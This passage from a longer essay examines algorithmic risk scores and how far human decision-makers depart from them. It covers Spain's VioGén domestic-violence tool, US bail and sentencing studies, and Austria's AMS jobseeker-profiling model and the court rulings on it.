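In 2018 Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered to audit VioGén confidentially and free of charge, but the ministry did not agree. Eticas then carried out an external audit using public records and interviews with survivors. It found that 71 women whose partners killed them between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse, and that those in VioGén had been assigned risk levels no higher than medium. López Ossorio dismissed the work because Eticas had not used VioGén's data. This objection is weak, because the ministry had turned down the internal audit. He also fears that an external audit could endanger women and compromise police procedures. That is a good reason not to publish case files, but a small team could examine them under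 strict confidentiality.

Outsiders could run invented patients through the liver formula and discover that it put people with cancer at a disadvantage. If VioGén has a similar fault, people outside the ministry have little chance of finding it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes VioGén as likely to fall into the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act, so the law may eventually require more openness.

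The new version has not ended the dispute. In July 2026 the prosecutor María Eugenia Prendes denied that VioGén has failures (Peralta, *La fiscala de Violencia sobre la Mujer rechaza que existan fallos*, 2026). In August, after a killing in Murcia, the conservative People's Party said the regional government had already warned the ministry that the risk protocols needed revision (*El PP exige al Gobierno central que refuerce Viogén*, 2026).

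*Violencia machista* (Elia, 2026) reports that men had killed 47 women in 2026 by 25 November, and 1,388 since 2003. The long-run average is about 58 a year, so 2026 looks slightly better than usual, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The national total is also a poor test of the reform because most of the women killed in earlier years had never been in VioGén. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that eight victims had restraining orders when they died, so a correct assessment and a willing judge would not have been enough to protect them.

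The 2004 law that led to VioGén called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors to examine these cases and assess the man as well. Spain created several teams but cut the process back after the 2008 financial crisis. In October 2026 a specialist prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, but the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist, according to *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026). When VioGén flags a case as potentially lethal, it recommends that the court obtain a further expert assessment. If no unit has time to do the assessment, the judge has to decide from the police file and the score.

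## Bail decisions: judges who may depart from a risk score

Unlike Spanish police officers, who may raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, American judges who see a risk score before deciding on bail may depart from it in either direction, and many often do. Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so researchers have been able to compare judges who dealt with similar defendants and estimate whether overrides improve decisions. Nobody has done this for Britain's transplant surgeons or Spain's police.

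### What the judge decides

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person may go home until the case is over. The judge can release the person on a promise to return to court, add conditions such as supervision or drug testing, or set bail, a sum of money that the person must deposit to get out. Those who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps courts use pretrial tools, quotes the Supreme Court's principle that before trial "liberty is the norm" and detention is the exception. Yet Albright notes that people awaiting trial make up about two-thirds of those in American jails, and judges usually decide on bail within minutes.

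Judges mainly weigh the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. State laws differ on how much each should count. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites New York's law as one under which only the risk of a missed court date counts.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organisation, created the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013. APPR reports that Arnold Ventures collected data on 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about 750,000 of them. The other cases had incomplete data or involved people who had stayed in jail and so had no conduct on release to record.

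The tool uses nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier convictions for violent offences, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. It does not use race or sex. It also leaves out employment, housing, mental health and drug use, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

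The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome. The developers rounded these effects to whole numbers, so a factor that multiplied the odds of a missed court date by 2.2 would add two points. The original model multiplies the effects, so adding points only approximates it.

The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local framework then turns these results into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, the framework reflects the county's resources and tolerance for risk, and the recommendation is either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

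### The people whose conduct nobody sees

Judges' predictions are hard to compare with a score's because courts see only how released defendants behave. Suppose a judge has 100 defendants with identical records, releases 80 and jails 20. Eight of the 80 miss court or commit a new crime, a rate of 10%. A formula gives all 100 the same score and would have released them all.

If the judge chose the 20 for no good reason, about two of them would have caused trouble, and the formula's rate would also have been 10%. If the judge correctly sensed danger in all 20, the formula's rate would have been 28%. The court's records would look the same in both cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't solve it by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that the record leaves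 out.

The problem affects judges as well as researchers. A judge may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they released, but will probably never find out that someone they jailed was harmless.

Judges may also have aims other than prediction. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have thought that jail would make the defendant lose a job or that a small theft did not justify jail. Even judges who agree on the risk can disagree about how much risk to accept. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bail decisions are easier to study than sentences because the law gives bail judges fewer aims to pursue.

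Researchers can recover some of the missing information by comparing judges. If courts assign cases to judges at random, a lenient judge will release many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. The conduct of these defendants after release gives an estimate of what would have happened if the strict judge had released similar people.

### A simulation in New York

The best-known estimate of what an algorithm could achieve comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine learning model on bail cases from New York City and simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, rather than offences such as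 robbery.

The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. When the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges, its decisions led to less crime than the judges' own. This model reproduced the judges' general habits but left out much of their variation from case to case, which suggests that a good deal of that variation was noise.

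Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges value, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes improved the results. Using it for every decision improved or worsened them, depending on how much weight one gave to crime and to jailing.

These simulations replace the judge with the algorithm. Courts that adopt a risk score normally leave the decision to the judge, so the benefit depends on when judges depart from the score.

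### Most overrides made things worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined real overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own tool, which, like the PSA, uses criminal history and age and gives scores from 1 to 6. In 37,855 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all its recommendations.

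The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency did not count as a mistake. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used the cases of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. Without such an estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

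With the estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, so they were safer on average than those released. The 14.7% estimate is uncertain enough that the jailed group may have been somewhat riskier, but there is little sign that the judges had identified the dangerous defendants.

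The study is strong evidence against these overrides, but weaker evidence against judgement formed in a hearing. The judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor. The information the judges had that the algorithm did not use therefore came largely from the report, such as a missing telephone number or a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might threaten a witness.

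### What the better judges noticed

The better judges differed from the others in their use of facts outside the score. The two groups overrode the algorithm about as often, in similar cases, and used the facts in the score in much the same way. They had similar years of experience and political affiliations. A court that monitored only override rates would not have identified the better judges.

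The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors in the report, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often. The better judges made more use of supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, and orders not to contact a victim.

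Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges. The better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. The survey is small, but its results fit the court records. A judge who knows that a defendant has an addiction can require treatment, and one who knows that a defendant has only $50 can see that setting bail at $500 will keep that person in jail.

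Sometimes the irrelevant information came from another case. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over their next four shifts, with no detectable improvement in the conduct of those released. Usually, a different judge had released the person arrested. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. It came from the weaker judges, with no clear change among the better ones.

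A court could not reliably limit overrides to the better judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them, even with over three years of data. A background in law enforcement was the only characteristic that predicted performance, and former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. A court could more easily teach all its judges to ask about addiction and money, and to ignore an out-of-state address.

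### A recommendation can protect a judge from blame

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who received both a prediction and a recommendation. Albright could separate the two because Kentucky happened to introduce them at different times. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change.

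Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for those defendants compared with high-risk ones. The recommendation caused only part of this increase, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated how often judges had ignored it by comparing defendants just on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. These defendants had different labels but received the same recommendation, so any jump in decisions at that line showed that judges were using the label. Judges seem to have used it in about 80% of cases before the policy. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

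Albright then looked at people who faced a minor charge and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to know that these people were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The Kentucky data can't show what the judges were thinking, and some may have just been obeying a new state policy. But the effect in obvious cases is hard to explain by judges learning something about the defendant.

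In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied risk tools used for sentencing in Virginia. One tool, for sex offenders, authorised longer sentences for those with high scores but did not provide for shorter sentences for the others. Average sentences nevertheless fell. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically by giving them an answer to critics of a lenient sentence.

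This protection from blame can improve decisions. A judge who believes a defendant is harmless but fears the headlines can release the defendant if a recommendation supports it. But a judge who has doubts about jailing someone can just as easily follow a recommendation to detain, and a jailed defendant has no chance to prove the score wrong. The effect therefore depends on where the people who wrote the recommendations set the threshold for detention.

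The protection may also be unequal. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes earlier work by Albright showing that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or past.

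*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations.

| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
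| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges in the trial agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when they had not seen it and about 76% of the time when they had the printout, so the score seems to have changed roughly one decision in 18. As with VioGén, much of the agreement would have existed without the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but that figure comes from the judges who had not seen it.

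The printouts did not measurably change the judge's errors. The trial could test this despite the selective labels problem, because random assignment gave both groups about the same number of defendants who would behave well if released. If more of these defendants had been released on a signature in one group, fewer of them must have faced unnecessary cash bail there. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

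Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, especially for non-white defendants, without clearly preventing more misconduct. In the cases without a printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. A harsher rule will produce more false alarms even if it ranks people equally well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate constant, so the two studies' findings do not necessarily conflict. The Wisconsin result partly reflects the county's threshold, and with a different threshold the same scores might have led to the release of a lower-risk group.

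These results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge decided cases with and without printouts. If the judge learned from the printouts which facts to look for, the habit could have carried over into the cases without them and hidden some of the benefit. Still, the trial does not support the hope that a judge with a score will automatically outperform a judge alone.

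### Mercy and prejudice in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing tool for nonviolent offenders, which its courts began using in the early 2000s, recommended that low-risk people receive an alternative to jail or prison. These recommendations influenced judges, although judges followed fewer than half of them. Offenders whose scores just qualified them for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

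Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool moved punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones, without reducing the total. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. Introducing the tool raised a young defendant's chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to an older defendant's. The rise would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations.

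A researcher who judged these decisions only by reoffending would count the leniency as a mistake, but many people would call it justice, and the judges were probably lenient on purpose. For the same reason, Kleinberg's simulations may overstate how badly judges predict. A reluctance to jail teenagers could also influence bail decisions, even where the law says that only risk should count.

Judges, who were free to depart from the score, sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities grew after it was introduced, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities.

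Prejudice is the more likely explanation for this pattern. The judges may have known facts about some of these defendants that justified treating them differently, but nobody has shown that such facts explain it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges were also more lenient to people who had a job or were married. This could reflect useful knowledge about who will stay out of trouble, or just sympathy for people with respectable lives.

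In the final version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, imprisonment would have fallen but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Virginia could have avoided some of that increase by leaving age out of the score. This would have made the predictions less accurate, since age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, but it would have made leniency toward young defendants a public rule that applied regardless of race.

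### Judges who ignored the tool

Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 people there about it, including 15 judges. The judges called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The commission that built the tool found in an early analysis that it had not affected sentencing.

Pruss found that even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool, which suggests that judges were not simply defending their independence. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed most of the information the tool originally showed. For people at either low or high risk, judges saw only the words "Additional Information", with no indication of which it was. The words meant that the court should consider ordering a background report. Some counties ordered these reports routinely and others seldom did, whatever the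 tool recommended. Judges had also been poorly informed about the tool.

Pruss reached only 17% of the judges she approached, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about such tools than most, so we can't tell from the study how common this reaction is elsewhere. But a judge who ignores a box labelled "Additional Information" may not have exercised any judgement about the person in court.

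### The rules judges already follow

If judges decide mostly by habit, a formula may replace less individual attention than its critics fear. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates there hear from a prosecutor and a public defender before deciding whether to release someone on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment.

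The researchers tried to reproduce each of 21 magistrates' decisions with a small decision tree, a series of up to five yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of them, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions. But the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so always predicting refusal would also have matched most of their decisions. The researchers had also set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's total.

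Decisions on similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate made them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. A young defendant's freedom could therefore depend on which magistrate was on duty.

The unexplained cases are the most likely to reflect individual judgement. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or some detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database did not contain. Such details are equivalent to Meehl's broken leg. But the study does not include the defendants' later conduct, so it can't show how often the magistrates were right.

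### What a hearing can do besides predict

There would still be reason to hold hearings if the formula were more accurate. Manchanda and colleagues argue that people will always need recourse, meaning someone who can act when the algorithm is wrong or its information about them is incorrect. Errors are common in criminal records. Even if a formula has the lowest error rate of any method, a man may be jailed because a clerk put someone else's conviction on his record. He then needs someone who will listen to him, check the record and release him.

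A defendant also has an interest in hearing the reasons for the decision and in having an identifiable person answer for it. Someone jailed before trial has not been found guilty by any court, and could reasonably want a chance to reply even if replies rarely changed the outcome and a formula would make fewer mistakes across all defendants. Somebody also has to decide whether the risk justifies jail in each case.

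These arguments support real hearings more than they support the practice in many courts. A five-minute video call with a judge who has already decided gives the defendant little chance to correct a mistake. A recommendation also weakens the argument from responsibility, because the judge can blame the score and the score's designers can answer that the judge was free to ignore it.

A court could reduce this problem by requiring judges to give a short reason for every decision, including those that follow the recommendation. That would leave a record of which private facts judges relied on, and the court could later check whether those facts predicted anything.

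## Which jobseekers get help: Austria's employment service algorithm

Researchers could study the overrides of American bail judges because the judges had made thousands of them. Austria's employment service also built a score and let its advisers override it, but a regulator stopped the system before it was used nationally. The Austrian courts then took five years to settle whether the advisers or the score would have made the decisions.

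Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), helps unemployed people find work and pays for training, wage subsidies and temporary jobs. In 2016 it began developing the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), a tool to estimate each person's job prospects, and it started a pilot at the end of 2018. Advisers throughout Austria would have had to use the tool from 1 January 2021. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), the AMS wanted to make consultations more efficient, support more effective, and decisions more uniform and less arbitrary.

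### Two forecasts and three groups

AMAS compared each jobseeker with people who had registered as unemployed in earlier years. It forecast the jobseeker's chances of unsubsidised work over the next seven months and, separately, over the next two years. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter designed the model for the AMS at the research firm Synthesis Forschung and describe it in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018).

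| Group | Definition | Main support planned |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months | Quick placement, with more reliance on the person's own search |
| Medium | Everyone else | Most of the expensive training and job subsidies |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within two years | Cheaper counselling from outside organisations |

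The AMS reasoned that people in the high group would soon find work anyway, and that expensive help would not improve the low group's chances enough to justify the cost.

Accounts differ on how much support the low group would have lost. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, whose test of the model is described below, write that its members would have received no support measures from the AMS itself. But PPC Land, reporting on court documents, says they could still have used 90% to 95% of the measures, though not expensive specialist training. Lecture slides by the Austrian researcher Doris Allhutter add that young people, disabled people and those over 50 were supposed to keep full support. Under the planned rules, at least, a low score may have reduced people's support less than the public debate suggested.

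### Working out one person's chance

The designers published the weights for the seven-month forecast. The table compares an invented Austrian woman with a man who differs from her only in sex. Both are 35, finished an apprenticeship and look after a young child. They have worked in shops for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment.

| Fact | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
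| Sex | −0.14 | 0 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Caring for a child | −0.15 | 0 |
| Local labour market (type 3 of 5) | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| One earlier spell of unemployment | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Chance of 90 days' work | 61% | 67% |

A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total), turns each total into a probability. The man gets no deduction for his child because the model counted care duties only for women. His 67% puts him in the high group, but her 61% is too low for it. Unless her two-year forecast was very poor, she would have been in the medium group and had a better claim to an expensive course than he did.

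If she were 50, the weight for age would be −0.70 and her chance would fall to 47%. If she also had a health impairment, weighted −0.67, her chance would fall to 31%. Nobody outside the AMS could calculate whether she would then be in the low group, because that depended on the two-year forecast, for which Holl and colleagues printed no weights.

Some of the weights look odd. Spells of unemployment in at least three of the past four years add 1.98 to the total, more than anything else in the formula. This probably reflects seasonal workers, such as hotel staff, who lose their jobs every year and soon get them back. Taking part in an earlier support measure lowers the total by between 0.21 and 0.57, perhaps because advisers had chosen people who were already struggling. The weights are associations in past records, so they don't show that losing a job more often would improve a jobseeker's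 chances.

The formula also simplified the full system, which used a table of 81,000 combinations of characteristics and gave everyone with the same combination the same estimated chance of finding work. The system had separate versions for people without four years of continuous records, such as recent migrants and young people.

### Description and rationing

The deductions for women, carers and older people caused a public row when the AMS released the method. Johannes Kopf, who heads the service, replied that the pessimistic forecasts represented the "harsh reality" of the labour market. In a document defending the model, the AMS argued that employment history influenced the forecasts most, and that it had long used the same personal characteristics to define target groups for support.

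As a description of the job market, the weights are hard to fault on principle. Leaving sex out of the formula would hide the difference between men's and women's prospects, and probably make the forecasts worse, without making employers more willing to hire mothers.

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a lower score could also bring more help. The designers' own figures support this for newly unemployed people. Among cases with complete records, 39% of men's and 21% of women's were in the high group, and 3% and 5% were in the low group. The remaining 58% and 74% were in the medium group, where the AMS planned to spend the most.

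At the lower threshold, however, the same kind of deduction takes help away. Only 4% of new cases with complete records were in the low group, compared with 45% of cases that had lasted 12 months and 65% of those that had lasted 24. Among people in Vienna with fragmented work records, 29% were in the low group from the first day and nobody was in the high group, so a further deduction could only reduce the help they received.

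The critics' main objection was to this use of the forecasts. Allhutter and colleagues (2020) expressed it in the subtitle of their paper, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria: How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*. Others warned of self-fulfilling prophecies. If employers avoid people over 50, the records show that such people rarely find work. A model trained on those records gives them a poor forecast, the employment service spends less on them, and fewer of them find work. The next training data then confirms the forecast. The model could be accurate at every step while helping to bring about what it predicted. Jobseekers could do little about it, since they could not change their age or their work history over the last four years.

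### Who gains from a course

AMAS estimated a person's chance of finding work given the support that advisers had usually provided in the past. Unlike the British liver score, it did not compare prospects with and without help, so even a perfect forecast would not have shown who would benefit from help. The AMS assumed that people with middling chances would gain most from more support.

Suppose a course raises one group's chance of finding work from 50% to 55% and another's from 15% to 23%. The course helps the second group more, by 8 percentage points compared with 5. But an official who looks only at results will see that 55% of the first group and 23% of the second found jobs, and may conclude that the course is wasted on the second.

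Eppel, Huemer and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research checked the assumption in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (2022). They worked out which group AMAS would have put people in who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They then compared those who had received four expensive kinds of support with similar people who had not, and followed them for up to five years.

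All four kinds helped. Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in social enterprises clearly did more for the low group than for the medium one. Training by outside providers produced a larger gain in percentage points in the medium group, but a larger proportional gain in the low group. Grants for course fees added about as many points in both. The researchers concluded that moving money to the medium group would probably not have made the spending more effective. They also concluded that effects varied so much within each group that three groups were too crude a guide.

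The Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, which represent workers, commissioned the study. Its comparisons can adjust only for recorded facts, and advisers had chosen who got help. If they picked the people with poor prospects who seemed most likely to benefit, the average member of the low group might gain less than the study suggests. That would weaken the case against the AMS's plan, but it would also mean that advisers knew something useful that the forecast left out.

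### A test on young jobseekers in Vienna

Holl and colleagues reported that about 80% of new cases with complete records in the high group led to 90 days' work, and about 85% of the forecasts for the low group were right. They gave no such figure for the medium group, which held most of the cases.

The first outside test with real data produced less favourable results. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) used records and interviews from 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They rebuilt the version of AMAS for young adults from its published weights and evaluated it on 30% of the sample, about 200 people. The rules barred the AMS from putting people this young in the low group, so the model only had to separate the high group from the medium one.

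The model was right 67% of the time. But only about a third of the young people found 90 days' work within seven months, so putting everyone in the medium group would have been right about as often. The model's AUC was 0.65, at the lower end of the range for American pretrial tools.

Of 1,000 such jobseekers, about 330 will find work. At the rates in the study, the model would place nearly 100 people in the high group, but only about half of them would find work. The other half would miss out on priority for support they needed. About 280 people who were going to find work anyway would be in the medium group and might get help. An employment service trying to save money would dislike helping people who didn't need it, but failing to prioritise someone who needs support does more harm to the person concerned. The 66% threshold kept that error fairly rare, at 7% of those who did not find work.

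These rates imply that the model put only about 20 of the 200 test cases in the high group, so the 50% success rate among them is imprecise. But the researchers got similar results on all 678 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 50% and the 73% in the system's documentation.

In the version for young adults, being a woman raised the score, contrary to what the public argument would suggest. Young women in the test data found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points, but the model exaggerated the difference to 19 points. The published measures imply that it put about 21% of the women and under 2% of the men in the high group. Among jobseekers who would not find work, women were therefore much more likely than men to lose priority for help. The favourable forecast put these women at a disadvantage, as it did the man in the worked example.

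Achterhold and colleagues then tried several statistical corrections. One set different thresholds for men and women, which cut the 19-point gap to 2 points and lowered accuracy from 67% to 64%, a loss they consider tolerable. But the share of the high group who found work also fell, from 50% to 38%, so more of the people classed as able to manage alone would have been unable to.

The test covers one city, one age group and one year, and does not examine citizenship. It gives good reason not to use the version for young adults, but provides much less evidence about the main model, which used four years of work history.

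### What an adviser could add

An adviser would have confirmed or corrected every grouping. The rules required the adviser to interview the jobseeker in person first, about their wishes, career and reasons for being unemployed. The adviser also had to discuss the value the computer calculated with the jobseeker, and record any disagreement the jobseeker had with the adviser's assessment.

Advisers could learn a good deal in that interview. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, noted that AMAS left out motivation, the ability to look for work unaided, addiction, debt and housing. The facts it did include were coarse. It recorded health only as a yes or a no, so it could not distinguish a bad back that rules out warehouse work from an illness that rules out nearly all work. It used three levels of education, so an engineer and an art historian counted as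 the same. It sorted local labour markets into five types, but an adviser might know that a nearby factory was about to hire 40 people.

This private information takes time to collect, and saving time was one of the system's aims. The data protection authority argued that consultations had become so short that advisers might routinely adopt the computer's value. In a ten-minute consultation, an adviser may never hear about the debts, and would then have no reason to change the jobseeker's group.

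It also matters when advisers see the algorithm's result. *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), from the German e-government network NEGZ, describes AMAS as a "second opinion" in its slides on the later court ruling. But the Supreme Administrative Court recorded that the AMS meant the result to be a starting point for the discussion. Many advisers would then probably have seen it before forming their own opinion.

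It is less clear whether advisers had to justify overriding AMAS. The court's summary of the rules mentions a duty to record a jobseeker's disagreement, but no duty to explain an override. If no such duty existed, that was probably for the best, because having to explain only overrides would have encouraged advisers to agree with the algorithm.

The adviser's willingness to correct the score mattered more because Austrian law gives jobseekers no right to a particular support plan or course. A jobseeker who thought they were in the wrong group could complain to an ombudsman at the office, but could not sue to get the training.

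### Three rulings on whether advisers would decide

On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021 unless the AMS had a proper legal basis for it by then. It held that the law did not clearly allow the service to profile people in this way. It also considered AMAS to be automated decision-making, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but thought that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that some decisions might still rest on the score alone.

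The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It found that the guidelines clearly left the decision to advisers. If some advisers adopted the score without thinking, the court reasoned, they would be misusing the system, but that would not make the system unlawful. The court thus set aside the regulator's worry that advisers would, in practice, routinely agree with the score.

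Three years later, on 21 December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. It agreed that the AMS had a legal basis for using the data to assess people's chances. But two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the later human decision draws strongly on it. The Austrian judges therefore held that giving advisers the final say did not in itself rule out an automated decision. Training and guidelines might show that the grouping did not follow from AMAS alone, but AMAS could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other facts advisers would consider or how much weight they would give them, so it had to hear the case again.

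In this ruling, the judges wrote that they could not yet assess whether the AMAS score was decisive. In *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco at one point describe the ruling as treating the score as an automated decision, which goes further than the judges did.

The Federal Administrative Court supplied the missing findings on 1 September 2025 and again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, it found the advisers' involvement substantive because they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computer's value when their own assessment differed. They were trained in what the model left out and could see an explanation of each grouping. If they doubted a result, a colleague in the office could check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite a correction, and managers would monitor the changes and could step in if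 an adviser routinely accepted the computer's answer.

These safeguards are better than those of most systems described so far, and the monitoring is especially sensible. But the court was judging a plan, and when it saw "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions, it was predicting how busy people would behave. Spanish police officers also have the authority to raise a VioGén rating, but they accept about 95% of ratings, a figure no one could have worked out from the rules alone.

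The pilot might have shown how often advisers changed a jobseeker's group and whether jobseekers were better off when they did. A 2019 leaflet from the Austrian labour ministry had promised that a recognised research institute would observe the system in practice and report regularly. Achterhold and colleagues mention one study from the trial, but it was based on interviews with advisers, which can't establish either of these things.

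Much of the evidence is probably gone. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the ban also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the AMS deleted everything it had developed for AMAS, work that Kopf valued at about €2.5 million. The AMS won its first court victory weeks later. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the last ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use", but the AMS had already deleted the tool and had never introduced it nationally. Kopf has said the service will not revive it, and that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression.

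## Who is hired: job tests, automated interviews and the Workday lawsuit

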